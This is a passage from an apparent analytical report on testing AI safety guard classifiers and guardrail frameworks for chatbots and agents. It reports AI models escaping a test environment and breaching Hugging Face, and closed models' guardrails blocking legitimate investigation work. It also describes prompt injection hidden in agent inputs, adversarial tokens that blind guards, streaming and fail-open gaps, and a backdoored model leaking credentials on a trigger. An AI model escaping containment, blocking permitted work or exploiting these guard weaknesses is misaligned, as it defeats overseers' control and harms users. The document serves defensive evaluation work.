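| Guard | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
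| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

Aegis and WildGuard have the lowest errors, but both were trained on data that overlaps with one of the six benchmarks. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for six general-purpose language models that Hu tested as moderators. Kang and colleagues left confidence out of their study because some commercial guards don't return a score and they saw no clear evidence that the other guards' probabilities were calibrated.

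A company can often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two answers' logits by a constant. For example, a difference of 4.25 gives a score of 0.986, and dividing it by five lowers the score to about 0.70. In Hu's tests on the general-purpose models, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Verdicts at the usual threshold of 0.5 don't change, so the guard makes the same mistakes. A company that uses another threshold would have to adjust it as well. It would also need to choose the constant using labelled messages from its own service, because half of Hu's items are harmful, a share that real traffic seldom reaches.

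### Why the rankings reverse

The table shows each guard's position in each ranking, with the number of guards ranked in brackets. A dash means the testers did not include that guard.

| Guard | Recall, Harsh and colleagues (14) | Accuracy, Young (10) | Smallest drop, Young (9) | Resistance to attack, Kang and colleagues (5) | Average F1, GuardBench (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1st (4B version) | 1st (8B version) | 9th (8B version) | – | – |
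| WildGuard 7B | 3rd | 2nd | 8th | 1st | – |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 2nd | 5th | 7th | – | – |
| Granite Guardian 5B | – | 7th | 1st | 5th | 3rd |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 9th | 3rd | – | 9th |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11th | 4th | 6th | – | 13th |

Qwen3Guard, run in strict mode, had the highest recall in a test full of toxic language. In Young's test, its larger version had the best result on public prompts but the biggest drop on new ones. Its high starting score left more room for a drop, and many of the new prompts fell outside its taxonomy. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the harmless items in the first test, where many were nearly toxic enough to count as harmful, but only 9 per cent in Young's, where most were ordinary conversations.

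Granite Guardian 5B ranks differently across the tests partly because they measure different abilities. Kang and colleagues do not give a version number, but GuardBench lists only one Granite Guardian of that size, so they probably tested the same model as Young. Young's prompts were unfamiliar, but nobody had refined them to exploit guards' weaknesses. A guard can detect harmful requests reasonably well, as this one did on GuardBench, and still miss them when someone adds distracting text.

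Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items in Hu's test and 78 per cent in Young's, with false-positive rates below 5 per cent in both. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks shared online. Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content, so a prompt that only tells a chatbot to ignore its rules may not fit any of them. A company that wants to stop jailbreak attempts would count such prompts as misses, while one that only cares about the chatbot's final answer might not.

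The ranking of Llama Guard 3's two sizes also changes between tests. The one-billion-parameter version beat the eight-billion version in Young's test and in Kang and colleagues' average F1, by 0.485 to 0.423, and both studies suggest that larger guards are not necessarily better. But the smaller guard's results in the second study are what random guessing would produce. It flagged about half of the harmful items, and about half of its flags were wrong. About 80 per cent of the larger version's flags on messages between social media users were correct, but it missed many harmful items in other areas, which lowered its average. On GuardBench, the larger version ranked ninth and the smaller one last.

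## How to weigh a score reported by a guard's own developer

Outside tests take time and leave out many guards, so the first scores a company sees usually come from the guard's developer. Such a score can be accurate and still make the guard look better than it will perform in use. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what the developer counted as correct, which settings and data it used, and how it ran the other guards in the comparison.

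### What OpenAI counted as correct

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) first reports a score of 46.3 per cent for the larger model. This can't be compared directly with the F1 scores of about 0.85 that NVIDIA reports for its guard, because OpenAI used a much stricter measure. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. A guard that judged nine policies correctly and one incorrectly would get no credit for that item.

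A guard that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right 46.3 per cent of the time if its errors were independent (0.926^10). With five policies, 85.7 per cent on each would give the same result. OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the overall score of 46.3 per cent.

Even that accuracy would not determine the F1. A guard that classifies 926 of 1,000 items correctly has an F1 of 0.93 if half the items are harmful and its errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms. If only 50 items are harmful, and the guard catches 42 of them and raises 66 false alarms, its F1 is 0.53.

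OpenAI also measured F1 on two public datasets, which makes its results easier to compare with other developers'.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

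The guard beat gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from, by 14 points on the internal test but by less than three on each public set. The internal test's scoring method may explain much of this difference. With ten policies, the internal scores of 32.5 and 46.3 per cent would correspond to 89.4 and 92.6 per cent on each policy, a gap of about three points.

The comparison includes only OpenAI's models, so it does not help a company choose between gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. The results are good evidence that the extra training helped, and that a fairly small guard can match gpt-5-thinking on this kind of task.

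Most of the other tables in the report show how gpt-oss-safeguard performs as a chatbot. OpenAI advises against this use but tested it because anyone can download the model and try it. The larger model's perfect score of 1.000 on hateful requests means that it gave no unsafe replies, not that it would catch every hateful message on a forum. The multilingual results are for general-knowledge questions, so a high score in Hindi is little evidence of how well the guard applies a policy to Hindi text.

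### A different mode for each benchmark

The largest Qwen3Guard model has a headline F1 of 90.0 per cent on English prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives separate results for strict mode, which flags "controversial" content, and loose mode, which passes it. For the average, the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. A footnote explains this, and readers can calculate each mode's own average from the separate results.

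| Test | Published average | Strict throughout | Loose throughout | Best guard from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 85.0 | 85.0 | 48.8 | 80.9 |
| Responses in 17 languages | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 |

Qwen3Guard leads on English prompts only if its mode can change between benchmarks. In either fixed mode, it scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard that comes from a different team and is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD test. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode, and the choice of mode hardly affects its score.

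The team also compared versions of its four-billion-parameter guard with and without the "controversial" label. The guard averaged 85.8 on English prompts without the label. With it, the average was 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode was chosen for each benchmark. The label therefore helps by letting the operator match the guard to a policy, not by making the guard more accurate overall in either mode.

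That benefit is the best argument for the team's method. A company knows its own policy and can choose a mode to suit it, much as the team did for each benchmark. But the other guards in the table had no such adjustment, although some return a score, so the testers could have set a different threshold for each benchmark. A company also has to choose its mode before it knows the results, and the wrong mode can perform much worse. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts in 40 languages falls from 85 to 49.

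Strict mode is not always the better choice for a multilingual service either. In the multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another guard, the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. In the Qwen Team's test, strict mode scored higher.

### Test data that resembles the training data

A guard usually does better on data that resembles its training data. In *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) tested a small guard whose developers had fine-tuned it on ToxicChat's training set. Its F1 of 0.82 on ToxicChat's test set was the highest of any guard they tested, but it scored only 0.45 on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful and harmless conversations. The ToxicChat test messages were not in its training data, but they came from the same chatbot's users and followed the same labelling rules, which was enough to give it an advantage.

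*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measures this effect for a different kind of detector, a probe that reads a language model's internal activity. On eleven datasets, the researchers measured the chance that the probe would score a harmful item higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance averaged 0.849 when they calibrated the probe on each dataset and 0.728 on datasets it had never seen, so the probe lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A guard classifier trained on far more data might lose less.

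NVIDIA draws the internal test data for its current guard largely from the same sources as the training data, including internal collections and the Nemotron Safety Guard v3 dataset. Its published scores come from separate benchmarks, but one of these is NVIDIA's own Aegis 2.0 dataset, whose taxonomy the guard also uses. This overlap may not have inflated the Aegis 2.0 score much, since the guard's F1 on prompts is 0.86 there and 0.85 on the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuardTest.

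The advantage is easier to see for an older NVIDIA guard that the Qwen Team included in its comparison. It ranked first on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 for both prompts and responses, ahead of every version of Qwen3Guard. But it averaged 82.9 across all the English prompt benchmarks, behind WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen. A company whose policy resembles NVIDIA's could reasonably give the Aegis result more weight than the average.

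The Qwen Team had advantages in the Chinese evaluation. It used one of its translation models to translate some of the training data and a later one to translate public benchmarks into Chinese, so any translation patterns the two models share may appear in both the training data and the benchmarks. It also added an in-house benchmark on politically sensitive topics. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 on those prompts, while guards from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3, possibly because many of them follow policies that allow such content. Without this benchmark, Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen on Chinese prompts shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9, and in strict mode it disappears.

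Test items from any public benchmark may have been in a guard's training data. The developer can search that data for copies, but a simple search will miss translations and paraphrases, so a high score on a well-known benchmark always leaves some doubt.

### The choice of benchmarks and rivals

Two of the seven benchmarks in Qwen3Guard's English prompt average, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both. They also do little to separate good guards from mediocre ones. Llama Guard 3 scored at least 99 on each, but only 53.8 on ToxicChat. Excluding them lowers Qwen3Guard's headline average from 90.0 to 86.1 and its average in either fixed mode to about 81.

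The Qwen Team mostly followed WildGuard's selection of benchmarks, so it did not pick them to flatter its own guard. But a standard selection can still overstate how well guards work. Bassani and Sanchez score such datasets by recall alone, and warn that these datasets can reveal a guard's weaknesses but can't establish that it is good in general.

Comparisons also depend on how carefully the developer tests other people's models. Bassani and Sanchez first ran a general-purpose Mistral model with the moderation prompt that Mistral recommended, and it scored an F1 of 0.804 on their combined English prompts. MD-Judge, a guard built by fine-tuning a Mistral model, scored 0.861. When they gave the general-purpose model MD-Judge's policy, its score rose to 0.856, so nearly all of the guard's apparent advantage came from a better description of what to look for. But on one set of conversations,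 the new policy lowered the general-purpose model's F1 from 0.648 to 0.427. A tester who tries only one prompt can easily underrate a model by accident.

Some guards also score differently each time they take the same test. *DynaGuard* (2025) ran each test several times and reports the standard deviation of F1 across runs. It was below one point in nearly every test of the DynaGuard models, but between 5 and 12 points for ShieldGemma. If a developer's own guard beats a single run of a guard like ShieldGemma by four points, the difference could be due to chance.

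Averages may also hide opposite changes in different areas. NVIDIA tested its guard on five custom policies, with and without written reasoning, and the average score was about 0.82 without it and 0.83 with it. But reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered the score for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. NVIDIA publishes all ten results, so a film company can see that it should probably leave reasoning off.

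### IBM's use of an outside benchmark

A developer can avoid some of these problems by citing a test that someone else designed. In "IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark", IBM reports that its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The top four scored 85 or 86 per cent, compared with 76 to 82 per cent for guards from NVIDIA and Meta. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre chose the data and scoring before IBM released these guards, so IBM could not have selected either to suit its models.

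IBM describes GuardBench too broadly, as a measure of how well guards detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. Bassani and Sanchez deliberately excluded datasets designed to test jailbreaks and adversarial attacks, and kept only the plain harmful requests from them. None of the 40 datasets tests for hallucination either. Granite Guardian may detect jailbreaks and hallucinations well, but its place on this leaderboard isn't evidence that it does.

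The six places also belong to versions of one family of guards, so they are closer to one good result than six. The leaderboard leaves out WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, so "top" means the best of the guards tested.

Although the benchmark was new to IBM, 35 of its 40 datasets come from earlier public work, and IBM had already reported results on at least two of them, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. An IBM researcher told the company's writer that the guards had done well "on benchmarks we hadn't tested them on", which is true of many of the datasets but not all.

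An outside score can also be higher than the developer's own. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM reported an F1 of 0.758 and a recall of 0.735 for the 3.0 8B version on a pool of public datasets. The same version came second on GuardBench, with about 86 per cent. The gap mainly reflects different data and different ways of combining it.

### The case for developers' own scores

Developers know what their guard is supposed to do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation set, it supplied the internal policies the set had been written for, and adapted one that had changed since the items were labelled. Outsiders have to write their own policy or guess. Harsh and colleagues did not publish the policies they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's low recall in their test was due to the model itself. Most of their items also came from RealToxicityPrompts,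 which Bassani and Sanchez had left out of GuardBench because an automated tool produced its labels.

The reports also contain results that don't help sell the developers' products, so they are unlikely to be invented. OpenAI reports that its internal reasoner did better than the guard it released, and that a dedicated classifier trained on good examples can do better too. The Qwen Team reports results for each mode separately, and these show that its lead on English prompts depends on switching between modes. Much of the criticism in this section relies on these reports.

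Publishing a guard's weights lets others check its scores, which discourages exaggeration. The DynaGuard researchers reran NVIDIA's earlier guard and reproduced every score they tried except its F1 on WildGuardTest. NVIDIA's figure may still be right, because the guard's F1 on that benchmark had a standard deviation of nearly eight points in the researchers' runs. A developer that offers its guard only through an API can change the guard between the original test and the check.

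### An order of evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how much a company can learn from each about its own service, assuming the testers did each test competently.

| Evidence | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A headline average without a method | The developer claims that the guard works on something | What was measured, and in which mode |
| A reproducible test on public data | Others can check the arithmetic, settings and individual results | Whether the guard had seen similar or identical items |
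| An outside test on unseen data | Familiarity with the test items can't explain a good result | Whether the items and labels suit the company's policy |
| A test on the company's own traffic | Rates for its own users, languages and rules | How the guard will cope when users or attackers change |

To make a test reproducible, the tester has to publish more than the names of the datasets. Artificial Analysis gives the exact prompt or template for each guard and ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Anyone can repeat that test, including a developer who thinks it was unfair to a guard. As long as the method is public, it doesn't matter much at this stage whether the developer or an outsider runs the test.

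An outside test on unseen data is harder to check because the testers keep the items private so that developers can't train on them. Readers have to trust the labels, at least until the testers retire the items. A poor private test can therefore be less useful than a good public one.

A company that tests a guard on its own traffic can apply its own rules, but it may need to label a lot of messages. To measure a recall of about 85 per cent to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 200 harmful messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a random sample would have to contain about 200,000 messages to include that many. Reviewers can save time by labelling a larger share of the messages that at least one of several guards flags, and only a small random sample of the rest. The company then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and its estimate of the harmful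 messages that every guard misses will be rough.

The company should also choose its mode or threshold on one part of the labelled messages and measure the guard on another. If it uses the same messages for both, as the Qwen Team did, its figures will tend to be too favourable.

### What can be believed about Qwen3Guard

The headline F1 of 90.0 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard does not come from any single configuration that a company could install, but it suggests that the guard can fit both strict and permissive policies if the operator knows which is needed.

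In the detailed results on public data, the guard performs about as well as the best of its rivals on familiar kinds of English prompts, in either mode. It is probably better than them at judging a model's responses, because it leads there in both modes. The most convincing result is on responses in 17 languages, where it beat PolyGuard-Qwen by about three points in both modes on a benchmark that PolyGuard's own developers made. Its large lead on Chinese prompts is weaker evidence because it depends heavily on the in-house political benchmark.

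In Young's test, the same version caught only about 30 per cent of the new harmful prompts. This is not a fair estimate of its recall under its own policy, because there are doubts about those prompts and their labels. But no published test shows that it reliably catches harmful requests disguised as research or ordinary business, so a company should not assume that it does.

The guard also flagged about 9 per cent of Young's harmless prompts, a rate that would be too high for automatic blocking on a real service.

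None of these results comes from a company's own traffic. A business could reasonably shortlist Qwen3Guard, particularly for checking responses, and try both modes on its own labelled messages before deciding whether to let it block anything.

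## Guardrail frameworks and what a test of the whole stack shows

A company that has chosen a guard such as Qwen3Guard still needs software to control when the guard runs, which text it classifies and what happens after it returns a result. A guardrail framework does this by routing messages and tool calls through guards and rules while an application runs. Its settings affect how much harmful content gets through, even if the model and the guard stay the same.

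### A request's path through NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source framework that runs checks between an application and its language model. NVIDIA calls these checks "rails", and its *Architecture Overview* lists five types: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. The framework doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company can use it with either an open-weight or a closed model.

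Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to a colleague. Input rails check the employee's message first. They might run a guard classifier, mask a phone number or reject the message. They normally finish before the main model starts. To save time, the framework can instead run both at once and discard the model's answer if a rail blocks the message.

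The assistant then searches the company's files for the contract. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, retrieval rails filter and validate the passages the assistant finds, so that only trusted text reaches the model. This would be a natural place to catch hidden instructions, but eight of the 11 built-in retrieval checks listed in NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* detect or mask personal or other sensitive data. The other three look for text patterns or bloated context, or run a Hugging Face classifier. A company worried about prompt injection would probably have to supply a suitable classifier or write its own check.

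Dialog rails steer the conversation, for example by keeping the assistant to office work. When the model issues a tool call to send the email, another check validates it. The built-in version checks only the call's structure, without using a guard model. It could catch a call with a missing recipient, but a well-formed request to send the whole contract to a stranger might pass. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* therefore advises companies to use lists of allowed values, keep credentials away from the model and enforce permissions in the service that owns the data. These controls can still work when the contract has misled both the model and the guard.

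Output rails check the final answer before it goes back to the employee. They can allow it, edit it or block it.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that applies one set of rails to tool calls from several agents, so a company doesn't have to configure them separately for each one. Applications can also send the service retrieved text or tool data to check, without requesting a response from the main model.

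Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework from 2025, focuses more on agents. It combines a classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, a model that audits an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it, and a scanner for insecure code. The audit is meant to catch hijacked agents whose tool calls are valid and would therefore pass a structural check. But the auditor is a language model, so it can make mistakes.

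### Streamed answers and failed checks

According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, when an operator turns on streaming with output rails, the default setting sends each chunk of 200 tokens to the user before the rails check it. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream stops with an error, but the user has already received the text. The operator can have the rails check each chunk first, which keeps blocked text from the user but makes the answer appear more slowly.

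Each check covers the new chunk and the last 50 tokens of the previous one. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so a sentence around token 100 and another around token 300 never appear in the same check. An answer could pass every check even if its parts are harmful when read together. A guard that scores well on complete responses may do worse on these chunks.

A check can also fail to return a verdict, perhaps because the guard's server is overloaded. A system that "fails open" lets the message continue unchecked, while one that "fails closed" blocks it. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the outcome depends on the engine, the rail and the outside provider, and a company that writes its own check has to define what happens when that check fails.

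Suppose a guard misses 2 per cent of the harmful messages it checks and times out on 1 per cent of all messages. If the system fails open, the share of harmful messages that pass the guard rises to about 3 per cent. If it fails closed, the system blocks an extra 1 per cent of harmless messages. Failing open is more dangerous if attackers can cause timeouts.

Missing software can cause the same problem. NeMo Guardrails has two engines for running rails. One won't prepare a rail at startup if software the rail depends on is missing, while the other doesn't detect the problem until a request reaches the rail. By default, the framework falls back from the stricter engine to the other and logs the reason. A company that doesn't read the log could deploy a check that has never worked.

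The order of the rails matters too. A rail that masks personal data has to finish before any rail that should read the masked text. If the operator runs them in parallel to save time, the second rail reads the original text. Testing each rail separately could miss this mistake.

The framework has a function that runs the input and output rails without generating an answer from the main model. Testing the rails this way takes little compute, but it doesn't test how the main model would respond. NVIDIA also advises testing the complete configuration, including timeouts, malformed results and unavailable services, and says that no precision, recall or false-positive rate applies to every deployment.

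### The arithmetic of layers

If a model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests and its guard misses 16 per cent of the same set, the share that gets past both depends on how much the failures overlap. It is 3.2 per cent if the failures are independent, 16 per cent if the model complies with every request the guard misses, and zero if the guard catches every request the model would comply with.

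In general, if the two failure rates are *a* and *b*, the share *s* of requests that get past both lies between these limits:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *s* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Separate tests of the model and the guard can't show where the true figure lies within this range, which here is 0 to 16 per cent.

The model and the guard can fail on the same requests simply because some requests are harder for both to recognise as harmful. The table shows an invented test with 800 plain requests and 200 disguised ones. Within each group, the model's failures are independent of the guard's.

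| Requests | Number | Model complies | Guard misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 2 |
| Disguised | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 96 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) | 98 |

The overall failure rates are still 20 and 16 per cent, but 9.8 per cent of requests get through, about three times the 3.2 per cent found by multiplying the two rates. The upper limit of 16 per cent applies only to the mix of requests in the test, and an attacker who sends only disguised requests succeeds 48 per cent of the time.

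A second guard would help less than it appears to. If it has the same failure rates as the first, multiplying the three averages predicts that 0.5 per cent of requests get through, but in the example about 5.8 per cent would, even if the two guards' errors are independent within each group. Guards trained on similar data would probably share more errors. Limiting what the model's tools can do may be more useful than adding another classifier, because it doesn't depend on recognising a disguised request.

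Extra checks also block more harmless messages. If each of five checks blocks 5 per cent of them and the errors are independent, the stack blocks about 23 per cent. The figure could be from 5 to 25 per cent, depending on how much the errors overlap.

A company can avoid these assumptions by sending requests through the whole stack and counting the harmful responses. It needs a reasonably large sample. With 1,000 harmful requests, a measured rate of 9.8 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, small enough to rule out 3.2 per cent. With 50 requests, the margin would be about eight points.

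### Why guards for text do less for agents

Guards for chatbots usually check for harmful content, but an agent's action can be harmful because of who requested it. The same instruction to transfer $500 is ordinary if it comes from the account's owner and probably fraudulent if it comes from a web page the agent was reading.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of examples involving agents. On a set of 60 tool calls written for the study, it flagged 85 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of the acceptable calls. On examples from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged 54 per cent of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of ordinary user tasks.

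AgentDojo supplied only 35 attackers' goals, so the margin of error for the 54 per cent is about 17 percentage points. Trouble reading tool calls can't explain the drop, because the AgentDojo examples were plain instructions, while the other set contained tool calls. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content cover only some of the ways an agent can break its rules. Some of the AgentDojo goals contain nothing to show that they came from an attacker, so no guard could have identified them from the text alone.

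A guard may do better if the framework tells it where an instruction came from, but only if the guard is capable enough to use that information. Ray made 123 pairs of tool calls with the same action and wording. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output, so a guard that saw only the action could not tell them apart. A seven-billion-parameter model, prompted to act as a guard and shown the source, gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A three-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the rest.

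### Running the agent and the guard together

Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo tasks with attacks hidden in the content it read. In some runs, a guard scored each tool call and blocked any that scored above a threshold. The table gives the results for 949 runs without a guard and 949 with each of two guards.

| Guard | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
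| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller model stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 runs set in a simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a guard. The smaller model still blocked 85 per cent of the tool calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent, a loss that a count of successful attacks would not show.

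The larger guard model's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance across all the tasks. When Ray repeated 389 runs and compared each one with and without this guard, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray's explanation for the 22 is that a block changes what the agent does next, which can lead it into a different attack. Some of the 22 may be due to chance, since the counts varied slightly when Ray repeated the runs.

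How an agent responds to being blocked can change the outcome even if the guard's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a guard misses 16 per cent of harmful actions. If the agent gives up after one block, the harmful action succeeds 16 per cent of the time. If it tries up to three variations and the guard's errors are independent, at least one gets through about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.84³). Ray proves more generally that results for the guard, even combined with records of the agent running without it, can't always determine how the two will perform together.

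*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found a similar gap in tests of agents that operate a computer. The tests used closed models prompted to act as guards, so the results don't measure any of the downloadable classifiers. The tests also didn't include an attacker. In one task, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent has to do it without deleting the rest of the browsing history.

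The researchers first asked the guards to classify 324 individual actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 79.9 per cent. Its precision and F1 for unsafe actions imply that it caught about 69 per cent of them.

An agent then attempted 45 complete tasks. Without a guard, it finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini checking each action, it still finished 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped two others, one that had been unsafe without it and one that had been safe. Both stopped runs ended when the agent used up its allowed retries.

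If Gemini had caught 69 per cent of the 17 unsafe runs, only about five would have remained. It may have fallen short mainly because these tasks involved subtler dangers than most of the individual actions did. Of the 324 actions, 58 came from tasks of this kind, and Gemini classified only half of those 58 correctly. Forty-five tasks are too few to estimate the guard's effect precisely, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

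Other researchers designed DeAction, another guard in the study, specifically to check a computer agent's actions. It was 84 per cent accurate on its designers' own benchmark. With the same underlying model, it was 58 per cent accurate on OSGuard and caught only 21 per cent of unsafe actions. A guard's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark, and a company can't assume that a guard built for agents will suit its own agent.

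Some rules don't depend on a guard's judgment. Ray gives the example of a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. Software with reliable records of the amounts, recipients and date can enforce this limit exactly by blocking any transfer that would exceed it. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a guard to recognise personal data, which it may miss. A test of the transfer limit mainly checks whether the company implemented it properly, while a test of the email rule has to estimate an error rate. A check that runs before an action can't enforce some rules at all. For example, it can't ensure that a confirmation follows every payment, because nobody can recall the payment if the confirmation never comes.

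### Four situations

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for visitors, controls the whole stack and expects few attacks. It can send a labelled sample of real messages through the stack to estimate how many harmful answers reach visitors and how many harmless questions the stack blocks. These estimates apply only to the configuration it tested. NVIDIA recommends recording the versions of the framework, settings, prompts and outside models together, and repeating the tests before changing any of them.

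A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so ordinary messages would not reveal it. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When used as a coding agent, the copy handed over a project's credentials after encountering the trigger. The museum could run thousands of tests without including the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file is the one its developer published.

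The same chatbot might attract hostile users, who can't remove the guard but can keep trying. If 2 per cent of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, a user has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about a 98 per cent chance in 200. A realistic test therefore has to include account limits and monitoring, and allow for banned users opening new accounts.

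If the host uses a published model and a published guard, attackers can download both, practise on their own machines, where the host can't see their failures, and then send only the attacks that worked. The host's private policy, thresholds and additional checks may stop some of these. To find out how many, the testers should be allowed to practise on the same public files. Even if they fail, their results are evidence only about the methods they tried, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

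An attacker can target an agent by writing the emails or web pages it reads. The user is honest in this case, so testing the guard on malicious user prompts would reveal little. The tester has to give the agent realistic tasks and tools, hide attacks in what it reads, and let it continue after a block. The tester should report successful attacks, completed tasks and blocked calls, because any one of these could be misleading alone.

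The attacker can also write text meant to mislead the guard. Ray added the same 16 tokens to the input of 11 models prompted to judge the AgentDojo goals. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models, and the other three showed no clear effect. Agents read a lot of text from strangers, so a company should test its guard for this weakness before relying on it.

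Someone who downloads the model to do harm can run it without a guard. Tests of a guarded stack do not cover that case, so assessing it requires tests of the unguarded model and of modified copies.

### Risk in a deployment and risk from a release

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in their joint guidance that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". As Help Net Security reports, they say risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 types. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft says that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, but that deployment affects how those risks materialise.

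This argument is strongest for a company choosing how to build a service. The company knows things that the model's developer doesn't, such as which actions its staff should never take, and it can write rules about them. When a new attack appears, the company may be able to change a filter much faster than the developer can retrain the model and publish new weights.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious failures either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA saying that misuse risks "are not unique to open systems". It also reports that OpenAI's closed models had escaped a test environment that month and breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model to investigate, because closed models' guardrails had blocked the work.

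The opposing argument concerns whether to publish the weights at all. Casper and colleagues write that external safeguards can be very valuable to release alongside a model, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. They therefore leave output filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open weights. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

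This argument is strongest when applied to the worst deployment. A developer can't limit its release to responsible hosts. Even if 9,999 of every 10,000 people who download a model guard it perfectly, the other person has an unguarded copy, and for some dangers one person may be enough to cause the harm. The Hugging Face attack doesn't refute the argument, because OpenAI still controlled its models afterwards and could shut them down.

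Each side accepts part of the other's case. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. An open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 praises the control that open weights give customers but also says they carry "real and distinct risks". Both sides also have commercial interests, since Microsoft and NVIDIA profit when companies run models on their cloud services and chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

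Most of the disagreement disappears if readers separate choosing a system from deciding to publish weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA offer good advice for a hospital choosing a system, but it doesn't show that a particular release is safe.

There is still disagreement about whether most harm comes from accidents and poorly configured services or from a few capable attackers. If it comes mostly from accidents and poor configuration, better guard stacks would prevent a lot of it, and withholding weights would mainly deprive legitimate users. If it comes mostly from capable attackers, guards on honest services would make little difference. The answer probably depends on the type of harm. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is mostly a problem on honest services, while a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if almost every host guarded it well.

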